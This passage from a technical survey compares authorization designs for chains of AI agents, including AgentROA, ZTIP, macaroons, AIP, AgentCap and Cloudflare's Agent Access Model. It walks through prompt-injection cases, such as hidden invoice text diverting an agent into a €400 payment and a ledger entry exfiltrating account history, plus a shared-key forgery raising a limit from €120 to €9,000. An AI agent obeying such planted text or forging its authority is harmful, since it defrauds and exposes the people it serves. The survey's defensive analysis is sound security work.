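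Miller lists a reference implementation of ZTIP in progress and a set of test cases, including broken, expired and widened chains. AgentROA's draft reports no implementation. In April 2026, Miller asked two IETF mailing lists for critical feedback on ZTIP. The archived thread contains two replies. Griffiths (2026) thought from a "quick reading" that the work would complement another proposed protocol, and the other correspondent invited Miller to join that protocol's mailing list. Neither examined or tested ZTIP's mechanism.

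No independent test of either protocol appears to have been published. Their security claims therefore rest on the reasoning in the drafts, and trying to break a working version might have revealed some of the gaps above.

### A reimbursement claim with four agents

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built and attacked a working system of their own design. It addresses the same problem as AgentROA and ZTIP, checking both the current sender and the inherited authority, but implements neither protocol.

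The experiment uses invented data for a patient claiming back the cost of medical treatment. A client program starts the request and passes it to the patient's agent, which writes the authorization. The authorization specifies a maximum amount, a beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. The hospital's agent validates the claim and forwards it to the insurer's agent, which decides on it.

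The researchers ran this workflow in four configurations, each adding one layer to the last:

| Configuration | What it adds | What the recipient can verify |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the ordinary A2A workflow | Neither sender nor authority |
| C1 | A signed statement about the caller, using an A2A extension called Secure Passport | Which agent is the direct caller |
| C2 | Evidence of the authorization and the path so far | Which authority the request inherited |
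| C3 | A new signature on every request | That this caller sent this exact request to this recipient |

The evidence in C2 contains the identity of the party that started the workflow, a hash of the authorization, the path, a validity period and a nonce (a single-use value). A message authentication code protects all of it. ICING also used such codes, but with a separate key for each pair of nodes, whereas in C2 every component that creates or verifies the evidence shares one key.

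C3 uses public-key signatures instead. Each agent signs with its own private key, and the others hold only its public key, which they use to check the signature. The signature covers the sender, the recipient, the time, a separate nonce and hashes of the request's text and most important data.

The recipient also checks that these pieces are consistent with each other. For example, the agent that signed the request must be the one named as the caller, and the path must end at the recipient. If any required check fails, the recipient neither acts on the request nor forwards it.

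### Fourteen attacks rejected, one accepted

Donno and colleagues tried 15 attack conditions:

| Attack | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a request in another agent's name | 1 | Rejected by the signature check |
| Changing the request's text, the caller statement or the evidence | 3 | Rejected because the signed hashes no longer matched |
| Changing the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or action | 5 | Rejected because the hash in the evidence no longer matched |
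| Adding an unauthorized agent or changing the destination | 2 | Rejected by the path check |
| Resending a request or reusing the evidence | 2 | Rejected because the nonce had already been used |
| Presenting expired evidence | 1 | Rejected by the time check |
| Widening the scope at one hop | 1 | Accepted |

The researchers repeated five of these attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. It also accepted all 400 legitimate requests, 100 in each configuration. These repetitions show that the software behaves consistently, but they provide little evidence about attacks the researchers did not try, because the same code should give the same answer to the same kind of input.

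In the accepted case, the researchers added `approve_reimbursement` to the scope that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The path check didn't detect the change because it verifies who handled the request, in what order and where the path ends, but doesn't compare the scope at one hop with the scope at the next.

The researchers tested only the path check, so they did not break the whole system. To widen the scope in a real request, an outsider would also have needed the shared key to produce a new authentication code. Still, the test showed that the system is missing a safeguard, the comparison that AgentROA and ZTIP both require.

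### How the limit rose from €120 to €9,000

In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues gave the attacker the shared key. This is a realistic assumption, because the hospital's agent legitimately needs the key to add its own step to the path. The agent then did the following:

1. It took a genuine authorization with a maximum of €120 and changed the maximum to €9,000.
2. It computed a new hash of the changed authorization and put it in the evidence.
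3. It added its normal entry to the path, recording that the hospital had passed the claim to the insurer. This step also computed a new authentication code with the shared key.
4. It created a new caller statement and a new request and signed both with its own private key.

The insurer's agent accepted the request. The signature was valid because the hospital's agent had sent it. The caller statement was accurate, the path was as expected, the authorization matched its hash, and the authentication code was correct. The insurer's own application checks also passed.

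No part of the cryptography failed. With a message authentication code, the key that checks a code can also create one. The insurer could therefore conclude only that someone with the key had produced the evidence:

valid code ⇒ a holder of the key made it,

valid code ⇏ the authorization is unchanged since the start.

The code proves that a member of the group sharing the key produced it, but not what the patient's agent originally authorized, because any other member can rewrite the authorization and produce an equally valid code. A larger group increases the risk, because a single dishonest or compromised member can forge an authorization.

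A public-key signature would have prevented this particular change. If the patient's agent had signed the €120 limit with its private key, the hospital's agent could have checked the signature but not created a new one for €9,000. Donno and colleagues suggest preserving such a signature along the whole chain, having each hop sign what it delegates, or using capabilities that an intermediary can only narrow, as in macaroons and the newer system Lineage.

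AgentROA and ZTIP both preserve the original signature, so neither would let the hospital's agent rewrite the limit. But the agent could leave the €120 limit unchanged and request €9,000. To catch this, the insurer has to compare the requested amount with the signed limit. AgentROA's algorithm doesn't make this comparison, and a ZTIP verifier may ignore the constraint. Preserving the originator's signature is necessary here, but the final service must also enforce the signed constraints.

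In the experiment, the patient's agent wrote the authorization, and the patient's delegation to that agent was only a symbolic entry. Even a perfectly protected chain would therefore have proved only what the agent wrote, not what the patient wanted. In Alice's case, the chain would prove only A's version of her request.

None of the 15 conditions involved an agent misled by text. If B were misled into signing the €400 payment, its signature would be genuine, and whether F refused the payment would depend on the limits that came with the request. With a shared key, even those limits might not help, because the hospital's software recomputed the code as part of adding its ordinary path entry. A misled agent might therefore get a false limit approved without knowing any cryptography.

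### Preventing replay

The two nonces in the experiment stop different kinds of replay. If the hospital's agent sends the insurer an exact copy of an earlier request, the insurer rejects it because the request's nonce has already been used. The agent could get past this check by signing a new request with a new nonce and attaching the old evidence, but the insurer would then reject the request because the evidence's nonce has already been used. Without this second check, one authorization for €120 could support three newly signed claims totaling €360.

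In Donno and colleagues' system, the recipient marks a request's nonce as used only after verifying the signature. If it did so earlier, an attacker could send a forged request with someone else's nonce and cause the genuine request to fail. The insurer's agent waits longer, marking the evidence's nonce as used only after it has also validated the claim.

This leaves a short interval between checking the evidence and recording its use. If two copies of the evidence arrive at almost the same moment, the agent might find the nonce unused both times. The researchers did not test this. Each agent also keeps its list of used nonces in memory and loses it when the program restarts, and the researchers did not test several instances of an agent sharing one list. An insurer with many servers would need to solve these problems before relying on the nonces to prevent double payments.

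After a restart, AgentROA requires a gateway to either restore its list from permanent storage or refuse envelopes issued before the restart until they expire. But the list in Michalak's draft records the envelope and the session, not the individual request. Read literally, the draft would reject an agent's second tool call under the same envelope, even though one envelope is meant to cover a whole session. A workable version would need a new value for each call.

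ZTIP relies mainly on expiry times. A verifier can also track the identifier in the user's signed statement to prevent its reuse in another session, but the protocol does not give each call its own nonce. ZTIP also leaves sender authentication to other protocols. In its OAuth version, the agent sends the signed chain alongside an ordinary bearer token, so someone who stole both could probably use them until they expired. A signature on each request, like the one in C3, would prevent this.

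### Cost and limits of the experiment

The researchers measured the time for security processing and the size of the data sent:

| Configuration | Median time | 95th percentile | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 0.02 ms | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | 1.09 ms | 1.47 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | 3.00 ms | 5.90 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | 5.11 ms | 13.21 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The full system makes the message about seven and a half times larger, and more than half of the increase comes from the authorization evidence. As with SAGA and token exchange, the added delay is small compared with the time the language models take, and the extra 3 kilobytes are unlikely to matter either. The system refused bad requests in median times between 0.02 and 1.8 milliseconds, but Donno and colleagues started timing at different points for different attacks, so these figures do not show which attack is fastest to stop.

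All measurements come from one Windows computer running Python. They exclude the network, connection encryption, permanent storage and communication between separate programs. A real deployment would be slower, particularly if several servers had to agree on which nonces had already been used.

The experiment also avoided the problem of distributing keys because the four agents had fixed public keys from the start. The researchers did not study how to replace or revoke those keys. The agents also did not choose whom to work with. The insurer's agent could reject an unauthorized intermediary because it already had the expected path. If A can pick a different bookkeeping agent for each job, F does not have the path in advance and needs another way to decide whether B belongs in the chain.

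## Capability tokens that each holder can only narrow

In the reimbursement experiment, the hospital's agent could raise a limit from €120 to €9,000 because the key for checking the limit was also the key for writing it. Some capability tokens prevent this. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction and pass the token on without contacting a token server, but cannot remove a restriction that an earlier holder added.

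### From capability lists to object references

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a paper about computers that run several programs at once. In their design, each program has a list of capabilities. Each entry identifies a resource, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. The operating system maintains the list, so a program can use its entries but cannot forge new ones.

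Object capabilities apply this idea within a program. The program consists of objects that send each other messages, and a reference to an object is also the permission to use it. Suppose A has a reference to an object that can read invoices and make payments. To let B only read invoices, A creates a second object that passes on only read requests, and gives B a reference to it. B has no reference to the original object, so it cannot request a payment. A can also build a switch into the second object that turns it off, which revokes B's access without affecting A's own.

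OCapN (Object-Capability Networking) extends this to objects on different machines. serefayar's essay *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI* suggests running each agent in its own vat, an isolated unit with its own objects. An agent can use objects in another vat only if it has received references to them. The essay also lists substantial drawbacks, including a steep learning curve, immature tools and few users. A company also can't easily adopt the architecture gradually. F is probably built for ordinary web requests, and adding a token to those is much easier than rebuilding F around object references.

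### How macaroons work

Macaroons are tokens of this kind. As Birgisson, Politz and colleagues describe them in *Macaroons* (2014), each has an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The service that issues the macaroon has a secret root key K and computes the signature in steps:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

HMAC is a common way to compute a message authentication code from a key and a message. Each result becomes the key for the next step, and the macaroon contains only the last result. Anyone who has s₁ can add a caveat and compute s₂, but getting from s₂ back to s₁ is computationally infeasible. (ICING's tag keys narrow in a similar way.)

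Suppose F gives A a macaroon that limits payments to €500. Before passing the job to B, A makes it read-only:

| Holder | Caveats | Signature in the token |
|---|---|---|
| A | `payment <= 500` | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, `payment <= 500`) |
| B | `payment <= 500`, `operation == read` | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, `operation == read`) |

A sends B the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but keeps s₁ to itself. B then sends the macaroon through G with a request to read an invoice. F uses the identifier to find K, computes s₀, s₁ and s₂, and compares the resulting s₂ with the one in the macaroon. They match, so nobody has tampered with the caveats. F then checks each caveat against the request. The request is a read and makes no payment, so F returns the invoice.

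When B follows the hidden instruction and requests the €400 payment, the signature still matches, but the operation is not a read and F refuses. B could try to change the token:

- If B deletes `operation == read`, F expects the signature s₁, which B does not have.
- If B replaces `read` with `pay`, it needs s₁ as the key for the new signature.
- If B adds `operation == pay`, the signature is valid, but F requires every caveat to hold and no request is both a read and a payment.

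As with token exchange, A has to narrow the authority before B reads the invoice. But A can do so without asking F or a token server for a new token, and without relaying B's requests.

F also never has to decide whether one scope is narrower than another, because a macaroon keeps every caveat and F tests the request against all of them. Services cannot reliably detect a widening step automatically because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, they lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes across hops. Comparing each hop only with the one before it can also lose restrictions. *NostrAgent* (2026), an identity system for agents, treats an empty list of resources as unrestricted, so a chain that passes through a hop with an empty list loses any earlier limits on resources.

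F also rejects a request if the macaroon contains a caveat F does not recognise. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, F works out which conditions are true of the request, then rejects the macaroon if any caveat is not among them. A ZTIP verifier, by contrast, may ignore a constraint it does not understand.

Macaroons are also fast. On the researchers' server, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 microseconds for an RSA public-key signature. In Python, adding a caveat took 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took 96.

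The main disadvantage of these tokens is that only F can check them, because checking requires K. If the company gave K to G so that G could stop bad calls early, G could also forge tokens, much as the hospital's agent forged its limit.

Birgisson and colleagues concede that macaroons' only real advantages over some earlier certificate systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. But Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard and a quirky, unpopular main software library among the reasons not to use macaroons, and presents a way to use standard OAuth fields as caveats. Li (2026) proposes an OAuth extension that would similarly let clients create narrower tokens themselves.

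### Requiring another party's agreement

The caveats so far are conditions that F can check by itself. A third-party caveat makes the token valid only if another named party agrees.

Suppose Alice asks A to pay an invoice and her company has a registry, R, of approved suppliers. A can require R's agreement as follows:

1. A picks a random key r. It encrypts r and the condition "the payee is an approved supplier" so that only R can read them.
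2. A also encrypts r under the macaroon's current signature, which F can recompute. It adds both encrypted parts to the macaroon as a caveat and computes the new signature.
3. B sends R the part meant for it. R decrypts this part and checks the condition. If the condition holds, R uses r to create a second macaroon, called a discharge. R can add its own caveats to the discharge, such as the payee's name and an expiry time one minute away.
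4. B ties the discharge to the original macaroon, for example by hashing their signatures together, and sends both to F.
5. F recomputes the original chain, decrypts r and verifies the discharge. It then checks the caveats in both macaroons.

R should name the payee in the discharge. Otherwise, B could get R's agreement to pay a genuine supplier and then pay the stranger. Step 4 protects B if B mistakenly sends a request to an impostor, because the impostor cannot reuse the discharge with its own macaroon.

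F does not need an account with R or to know how R reached its decision. Only A has to trust R and have a key for it. This also helps with privacy, because F can verify that a user met a condition without learning who the user is. But an attacker might add a third-party caveat to probe for private information, for example by tricking someone into using a macaroon that works only for members of a certain group.

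Third-party caveats can make a capability require acceptance at each hop. A could add one for B's operator, one for G and one for the bank, and F would refuse the request unless all their discharges arrived. The bank could make its discharge depend on a fraud-checking service, which would also have to agree. No later holder could remove any of these requirements.

In ICING, every carrier on the path has a veto by default, whereas with macaroons a party has one only if someone in the chain has named it in a caveat. The caveat can specify what that party must check. Requiring R to check the payee could stop the €400 payment, but requiring G to confirm that it had handled the request would add nothing. If a named party is offline, a valid request can also be refused. Birgisson and colleagues suggest an extension that lets any one of several parties give the required agreement, which would reduce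 this risk.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

A token needs public-key signatures if G or an outside firm must be able to check it without being able to forge one. In one design, the holder creates a new key pair, signs a statement that gives the new key part of the holder's authority, and passes the new private key to the next holder. The next holder can repeat the process but cannot remove the earlier limits, because it lacks the earlier private key. Biscuit, an open token format, uses a similar chain of signed blocks and includes Datalog, a logic language for writing conditions.

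Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds the Agent Identity Protocol on Biscuit, adding a way to find agents' public keys and rules for sending tokens over the Model Context Protocol, A2A and ordinary web requests. Its invocation-bound capability tokens combine identity, permissions and a record of the outcome in one chain. For Alice's total, the chain might contain:

| Block | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
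| Authority | Alice's company | Permission to read invoices and make payments, a budget, an expiry time and a limit of three delegations |
| Delegation | A | B's name, permission only to read invoices, and the reason "total the unpaid invoices" |
| Completion (optional) | B | A hash of the result and what the work cost |

Despite its name, the token is not tied to a single invocation. Someone who captures it can replay it until it expires, unless the connection or the service prevents this. The completion block proves that B reported a result, but not that the result is correct.

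The budget is an upper limit for each token, and verifiers do not track how much the holder has spent. If A gave B a budget for payments, F or the software that runs the agents would have to add up the payments.

For a single hop, AIP uses an ordinary JWT, which takes an average of 0.049 milliseconds to verify in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Prakash says each delegation in the chained format adds 340–380 bytes, although in his own measurements the first adds slightly more. A token with five delegations is under 2.5 kilobytes and takes less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749, or less than 0.1%. All these tests ran on one machine, so they don't include delays between data centres.

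Prakash also ran the attack trials himself, with 100 attempts at each of six attacks:

- using a tool outside the delegated scope;
- delegating more often than the limit allows;
- presenting an expired token;
- presenting a token that someone had signed with the wrong key;
- delegating without giving a reason;
- altering the token.

AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six attacks but did not catch the excess delegation or the missing reason. Those two attacks break rules that AIP introduces, so a format without those rules would not be expected to stop them. The requirement to give a reason is also weak, because B could write "paying a supplier" when it pays the stranger. The trials usefully show that the software follows its own rules, but Prakash treats misuse within the granted scope as outside the protocol.

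Narrowing also offers no protection if the first block is false. *InterSAGE* (2026), which describes a rival protocol, points out that a compromised root issuer in AIP can create a token with the full set of permissions. It proposes that an agent's developer sign an outer limit that the company operating the agent cannot exceed. An attacker who took over the company's issuer would still be confined to what the developer had allowed.

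### AgentCap

AIP's tokens may cover several tools for most of an hour. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), Suresh and Gao describe a system that evaluates every proposed call separately. A policy engine issues a token for one action on one resource, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. In their sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

The policy engine also checks where important arguments came from. If Alice named a supplier in her request, the engine can issue a token to pay that supplier. If the payee appears only in an invoice's free text, which the company has marked as untrusted, the engine refuses to issue one. This check could stop the €400 payment even if Alice had given her agents permission to make payments.

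An agent can delegate a token within the same session, subject to these rules, in which the prime marks the new token:

action′ = action, resource′ = resource, budget′ ≤ budget, expiry′ ≤ expiry, depth′ < depth.

The budget is the number of calls allowed, and the depth is the number of further delegations allowed. A can shorten a token's life but cannot turn a token for all payments into one for payments to a single supplier, because the resource must stay the same.

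A policy must also specify which types of agents may delegate to which. For example, it may let supervisors delegate to workers, with at most three hops. AgentCap rejects delegation between any pair of types that the policy does not list.

When the last holder makes a call, the gateway works back towards the root:

1. It verifies the delegator's signature on the last delegation.
2. It compares the new limits with a snapshot of the delegator's own limits from when the delegation took place.
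3. It checks whether anyone has revoked that hop.
4. It repeats these checks for each earlier hop, then verifies the policy engine's signature on the original token.

Every hop must be valid at the time of the call, and the gateway never relies on an earlier result. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to be suspicious of remembered results.

It is less clear whether arguments are still checked after delegation. The token's listed fields do not include the payee, and the gateway compares the call with the token's action and resource. If nothing checks the payee again when B uses the token, A could obtain it to pay a genuine supplier and B could then use it to pay the stranger.

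Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which hidden text is meant to divert an agent. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases and InjecAgent has 1,054.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
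| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

These are large reductions, but on InjecAgent the system also blocked a noticeable share of legitimate work. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and finalized them before the tests. A company would rarely have such a complete list of tasks in advance. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy had not marked an argument as sensitive or a field as untrusted, and real policies would probably have more of these gaps.

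The benchmark results also provide little evidence about delegation. Two small scenarios tested it directly, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

### Should holders be free to delegate?

AIP limits the number of delegations, and AgentCap also limits who may receive one. Alan Karp, who has worked on capability security for decades, thinks such limits often make systems less secure.

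In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp describes a user who is allowed to query and update a database but has no delegations left. The user wants to run a query with a program they do not fully trust. Delegating only query permission would be safest, but the delegation limit prevents it. The user might therefore give the program their own credential, which also lets it update the database in their name. The log then no longer shows whether the user or the program took each action.

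Whoever limits the number of hops must also know how other organisations work. If a bookkeeping firm that needs three hops later adds a security check, the extra hop will exceed the limit and break its service. A firm that cannot share its credential can still relay requests for someone else.

Karp would instead ask holders not to delegate, or to delegate only under a stated policy, and let them record a reason for any exception. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues that Karp edited, describes a similar experimental system, which warned people when a delegation broke company policy but let them go ahead if they justified it.

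This argument relies on how people behave. Karp expects most people to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs, but agents may not be as cooperative. Bucci and colleagues expect agents to ignore restrictions on delegation and share credentials more readily than people do, because threats of punishment are unlikely to deter them. If so, neither a strict limit nor a request will work well for an agent that has its own credentials.

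*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) argues for giving resource owners more control in dataspaces, where organisations share data under agreed conditions. With ordinary capabilities, whoever receives access decides alone what to pass on. In the proposed design, the data's owner limits what any sub-agent may do, and the holder can narrow authority further within that limit. The sub-agent receives a signed record of its identity and ancestry, and the system determines the sub-agent's rights when evaluating a request. Lineage, another 2026 design, similarly lets the resource server govern the delegation chain.

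Letting holders narrow their authority does not settle who may receive it, and the owner has a legitimate interest in who does. Alice's company may have agreed to let a bookkeeping firm see its invoices without agreeing to let the firm's subcontractors see them.

Suppose the firm's agent, B, delegates to a subcontractor's agent, C, against the company's rules. F should probably refuse C's request to make a payment, because the company may be unable to recover the money and most payments can wait. Refusing C's request to read an invoice achieves less, since B can read the invoice and send C a copy. If the company tolerates some exceptions, allowing and recording the delegation would give C a narrower token and the company a more accurate log.

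### Stolen tokens

A macaroon is a bearer token, but narrowing limits what a thief can do with it. Someone who steals B's read-only macaroon cannot use it to make payments. B can also narrow the macaroon just before sending it, for example by adding B's network address and an expiry time a few seconds away. A thief who intercepts that copy can do very little, but B's stored copy is still vulnerable.

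For stronger protection, F can add a caveat that requires a signature from a particular private key. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an Internet-Draft, does this with DPoP, a way to prove possession of a key.

The agent must then keep the private key secret, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models can do so reliably. A clever enough prompt might get one to reveal its key. A thief with the key could also add hops to the chain. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares ways to record delegations between organisations. In two of them, the receiving side's key is enough to add a delegation. If the delegating organisation must also sign, a thief with only the receiving side's key cannot add one.

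In the mailing-list discussion *Relevant to Jas's comments on my idea for AI agent safety*, Karp (2026) proposes keeping secrets away from the agent altogether. A proxy would carry all of the agent's messages, hold its keys and sign only requests that satisfy the user's policy, so the agent would have no keys to share.

In the discussion, Ben Laurie asked how the proxy would detect private data, since an agent could extract information from a confidential document without sending the document itself. Jasvir Nagra compared such checks to web filters that look for suspicious text, and argued that safety in a capability system should come from what someone has granted. Karp replied that the proxy could restrict permissions by giving the agent limited capabilities, but conceded that filtering data is harder. The proxy therefore seems more promising for protecting keys than for checking what a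 message reveals.

### Revocation along the chain

*Delegation technologies* (Karp, 2026), another mailing-list discussion, observes that delegation requires communication between the giver and the receiver, but revocation does not. A can revoke B's access without B's cooperation, but F has to find out. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes chains that any enforcement point can verify offline, without contacting anyone, but an offline check cannot detect a recent revocation.

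F can cancel a macaroon and everything derived from it by deleting the root key. To cancel only B's macaroon and those derived from it, F could keep a list of cancelled signatures that includes s₂. Because F recomputes every intermediate signature, it would find s₂ in each of these macaroons and could reject them. A would have to give each recipient a distinct caveat, such as the recipient's name, because otherwise two agents could receive the same signature.

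F can also add a third-party caveat that requires recent confirmation from a revocation service. A single short-lived discharge can cover hundreds of macaroons, but if the service is unavailable when the discharge expires, all of those macaroons stop working.

AIP relies mainly on tokens that expire in less than an hour. An agent's identity document can specify where to look for revoked keys, but Prakash's software does not enforce this check. If Alice cancels a payment job after five minutes, B's token could keep working for most of an hour.

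AgentCap can revoke access automatically. By default, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7, while each normal call raises it by 1% of the difference between the score and 1. An agent loses its write permissions after two consecutive abnormal calls and all its permissions after three.

These defaults could let an attacker stop legitimate work. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so a single refused call would lower the score to 0.56 and block further payments until the agent had made about 79 normal calls. An attacker could stop Alice's agent from paying her suppliers by hiding an instruction in an invoice, even though the system would refuse the fraudulent payment. Suresh and Gao report that the legitimate request in each of their trials still went through under 23 different settings, so the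 effect depends on which requests need a high score under the policy.

Designers must also decide how far a revocation should spread. In *xChk* (2026), an identity system, deleting an agent revokes the keys of all its descendants. This can revoke too much if B also works for another employee's assistant. According to Zhou and Zhang, a system called VERA lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority is still valid. That seems fairer, provided B cannot use the other employee's authority to finish Alice's cancelled job.

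Sometimes an agent's requests need to be restricted before anyone has revoked anything. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers an agent whose own credential is still valid even though an agent above it in the chain has become less secure. It proposes that security alerts about the earlier agent immediately restrict the later one's requests. For instance, if the company suspected that someone had taken over A, F could stop accepting B's payment requests during the investigation.

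### Authority that is narrower but still too broad

If Alice asks A to pay whatever is due, a caveat limiting each payment to €500 still lets B pay the stranger €400, as an OAuth scope with that limit would.

Requiring R to approve the payee would stop this payment, but B could still pay a genuine supplier twice or pay an invoice that Alice disputes. A could issue a separate token for each invoice, with the payee and amount fixed. To do that, A would already need reliable information about what was due, and in Alice's case finding that out is part of the job.

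Bucci and colleagues explain why this is harder with agents than with ordinary programs. Least privilege requires knowing which permissions a job needs. A conventional program's steps are known before it starts, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, so the minimum permissions it needs can change during the task.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) lets a delegator narrow more than the permitted operations and the number of further delegations. A grant also specifies a purpose, the labels of the data and where the agent may send results. In one example, an agent that may summarise confidential contracts delegates the formatting to a helper, which may return the result only to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the delegation before the helper proposes any action. In Alice's case, A could let B use invoices only to compute a total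 and send that total only to A.

Permissions that are narrow enough separately can still cause harm together. An agent might need to read invoices for one part of a job and send email for another, but with both permissions it could email the invoices to a stranger. AgentCap's policies can forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together in the same session. Its analysis tool checked all 28 pairs of the eight permissions in a customer-service policy and found that six were forbidden. It also found that the permission to delete a customer was unusable because the rules for obtaining it conflicted.

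Forbidding a pair of permissions also blocks jobs that legitimately need both, such as reading the invoices and emailing Alice's accountant a summary. F can check that each read is allowed, and the mail server can check that the agent may send email, but neither checks whether the invoices are going to the stranger.

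## Cloudflare's Agent Access Model: policy judged over the whole task

If B is allowed to read the invoices and to email the stranger, it can read the invoices and then email them to the stranger without failing any separate check. To stop this, a policy has to be applied to the whole task.

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, gives an example from a finance department. Every night an agent compares the records of the company's payment processor with the company's own. The company permits it to:

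1. fetch a settlement report from the processor;
2. read two of the company's ledgers;
3. open a support case with the processor if certain problems come up.

Someone hides an instruction in a ledger entry telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. If the agent obeys, the ledger server accepts a permitted read, the processor accepts a permitted message, and the account history leaves the company even though no one authorized its release.

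Steps that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. Suppose B is allowed to add suppliers to the company's register and to pay any supplier on it. The hidden text in the invoice could lead B to add the stranger to the register and then pay them the €400. Checking the payee against the register would not stop the payment, because the stranger would already be on it.

Even without sending data to the wrong place, an assistant that reads a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that no single source discloses. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where someone can work out a protected figure from a series of harmless-looking queries. Database defences, such as auditing queries and adding noise, do not carry over easily to agents that combine text from many tools.

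### Roles, attributes and relationships

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as accounts clerk, and assigns roles to people or programs. It is simple to run, but a role covers every task its holder might do. B would have the same permissions whether Alice wants a total or a payment.

Attribute-based access control uses facts about the request, such as its time, purpose and recipient, and the sensitivity of the data. This is more precise if the facts are right, but Surapani and colleagues point out that some of them may come from the model that the policy is supposed to control.

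Relationship-based access control decides access by the links between people and things. For example, Alice may read an invoice because she belongs to the team that owns the folder containing it. This model suits shared documents but cannot express whether a series of steps stays within an approved purpose.

A rule could use the agent's history as another attribute, for instance by blocking B from emailing outsiders once it has read a ledger. Information-flow control works similarly, labeling data and restricting where each label may go. But a component outside the model has to record what the agent has read, and every channel through which data can leave has to check that record before the data goes out. Cloudflare's proposal is largely about how to do this.

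### A ceiling that can only fall

Cloudflare published the Agent Access Model in August 2026. The company sells network security and access-control products, so it has an interest in companies adopting such designs. The proposal describes the parts a system needs and what each must guarantee, but reports no tests.

The model treats all the work on one task as a single run. When the run starts, an access engine computes a ceiling on what it may do:

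C₀ = task template ∩ user's authority ∩ agent's authority ∩ resource owners' policies.

The template is a list, written in advance, of what this type of task may involve. An action must fall within all four sets. The system then issues a credential for the run, for example by token exchange, and the credential expires no later than the end of the task.

Every action gets its own decision, based on which agent is acting, which task it is doing and which sensitive resources the run has already touched. If Cₙ is what the run may still do after *n* such events, then

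Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ.

This rule, which Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet, narrows authority over time, even if one agent does all the work, whereas attenuation narrows it when one party passes it to another.

Two components enforce the decisions. The harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, can check details such as the recipient of a message. The network boundary can block connections that bypass the harness. Instructions in the prompt don't count as enforcement, because hidden text can cause the model to ignore them.

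The harness also finalizes the whole request, including the arguments, before the check and then sends exactly that version. Otherwise B could get approval for one request and send another. A DPoP proof would not prevent this by itself, since it covers a request's method and address but not its contents.

In the finance example, the ceiling lasts ten minutes. The policy classes the processor's report as protected, so when the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model. The report's arrival also removes some permissions, so the harness then cancels work that depended on them, and the network closes the affected connections. The model receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed it is using the new rules.

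| Action | At the start | After the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the two ledgers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open a support case | Allowed | Refused |
| Post a summary to the finance channel | Allowed | Allowed |

The agent then reads the ledgers and finds the hidden instruction. It tries to open a support case, but the harness blocks the request. The network would also block a direct connection to the processor. Nobody has to recognise the attack, because the agent lost the permission before the model received any protected data.

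The summary is the only remaining way for data to leave. It has a fixed format, with a status and some totals but no free text, and it can go only to the finance channel. Silverlock concedes that data could still leak if the format is too loose, if someone has compromised the approved destination, or if a route exists outside the controls.

### Alice's invoices under the model

Suppose Alice asks for a total of her unpaid invoices. The company's template for totals permits reading invoices at F and returning one number to her. Alice is allowed to make payments, but the template doesn't include them, so they are not in the ceiling. When B follows the hidden instruction, the harness refuses the €400 payment. A read-only token would also have blocked the payment, and the ratchet adds no protection in this case.

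The ratchet matters if Alice asks A to pay whatever is due. The template then has to include payments, and the €400 is within the ceiling at first. The company could decide that reading an outside invoice removes the permissions to pay and to send email. When B requests the stranger's invoice, the harness would hold F's response until those permissions were removed for the whole run, so B could not get around the restriction by asking A to pay.

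Cloudflare designed the ratchet mainly to stop data from leaking, so using it to stop payments stretches that purpose a little. But Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which an agent that has read untrusted content needs fresh authorization before it may write anything in the same session.

But genuine invoices also come from outside, so once B has read one, nobody in the run can pay any supplier. The payments need a new run, and a new run inherits the classification of any protected data it receives. A list of payees from the first run would therefore put the second run in the restricted state too, unless an authorized step clears the list first.

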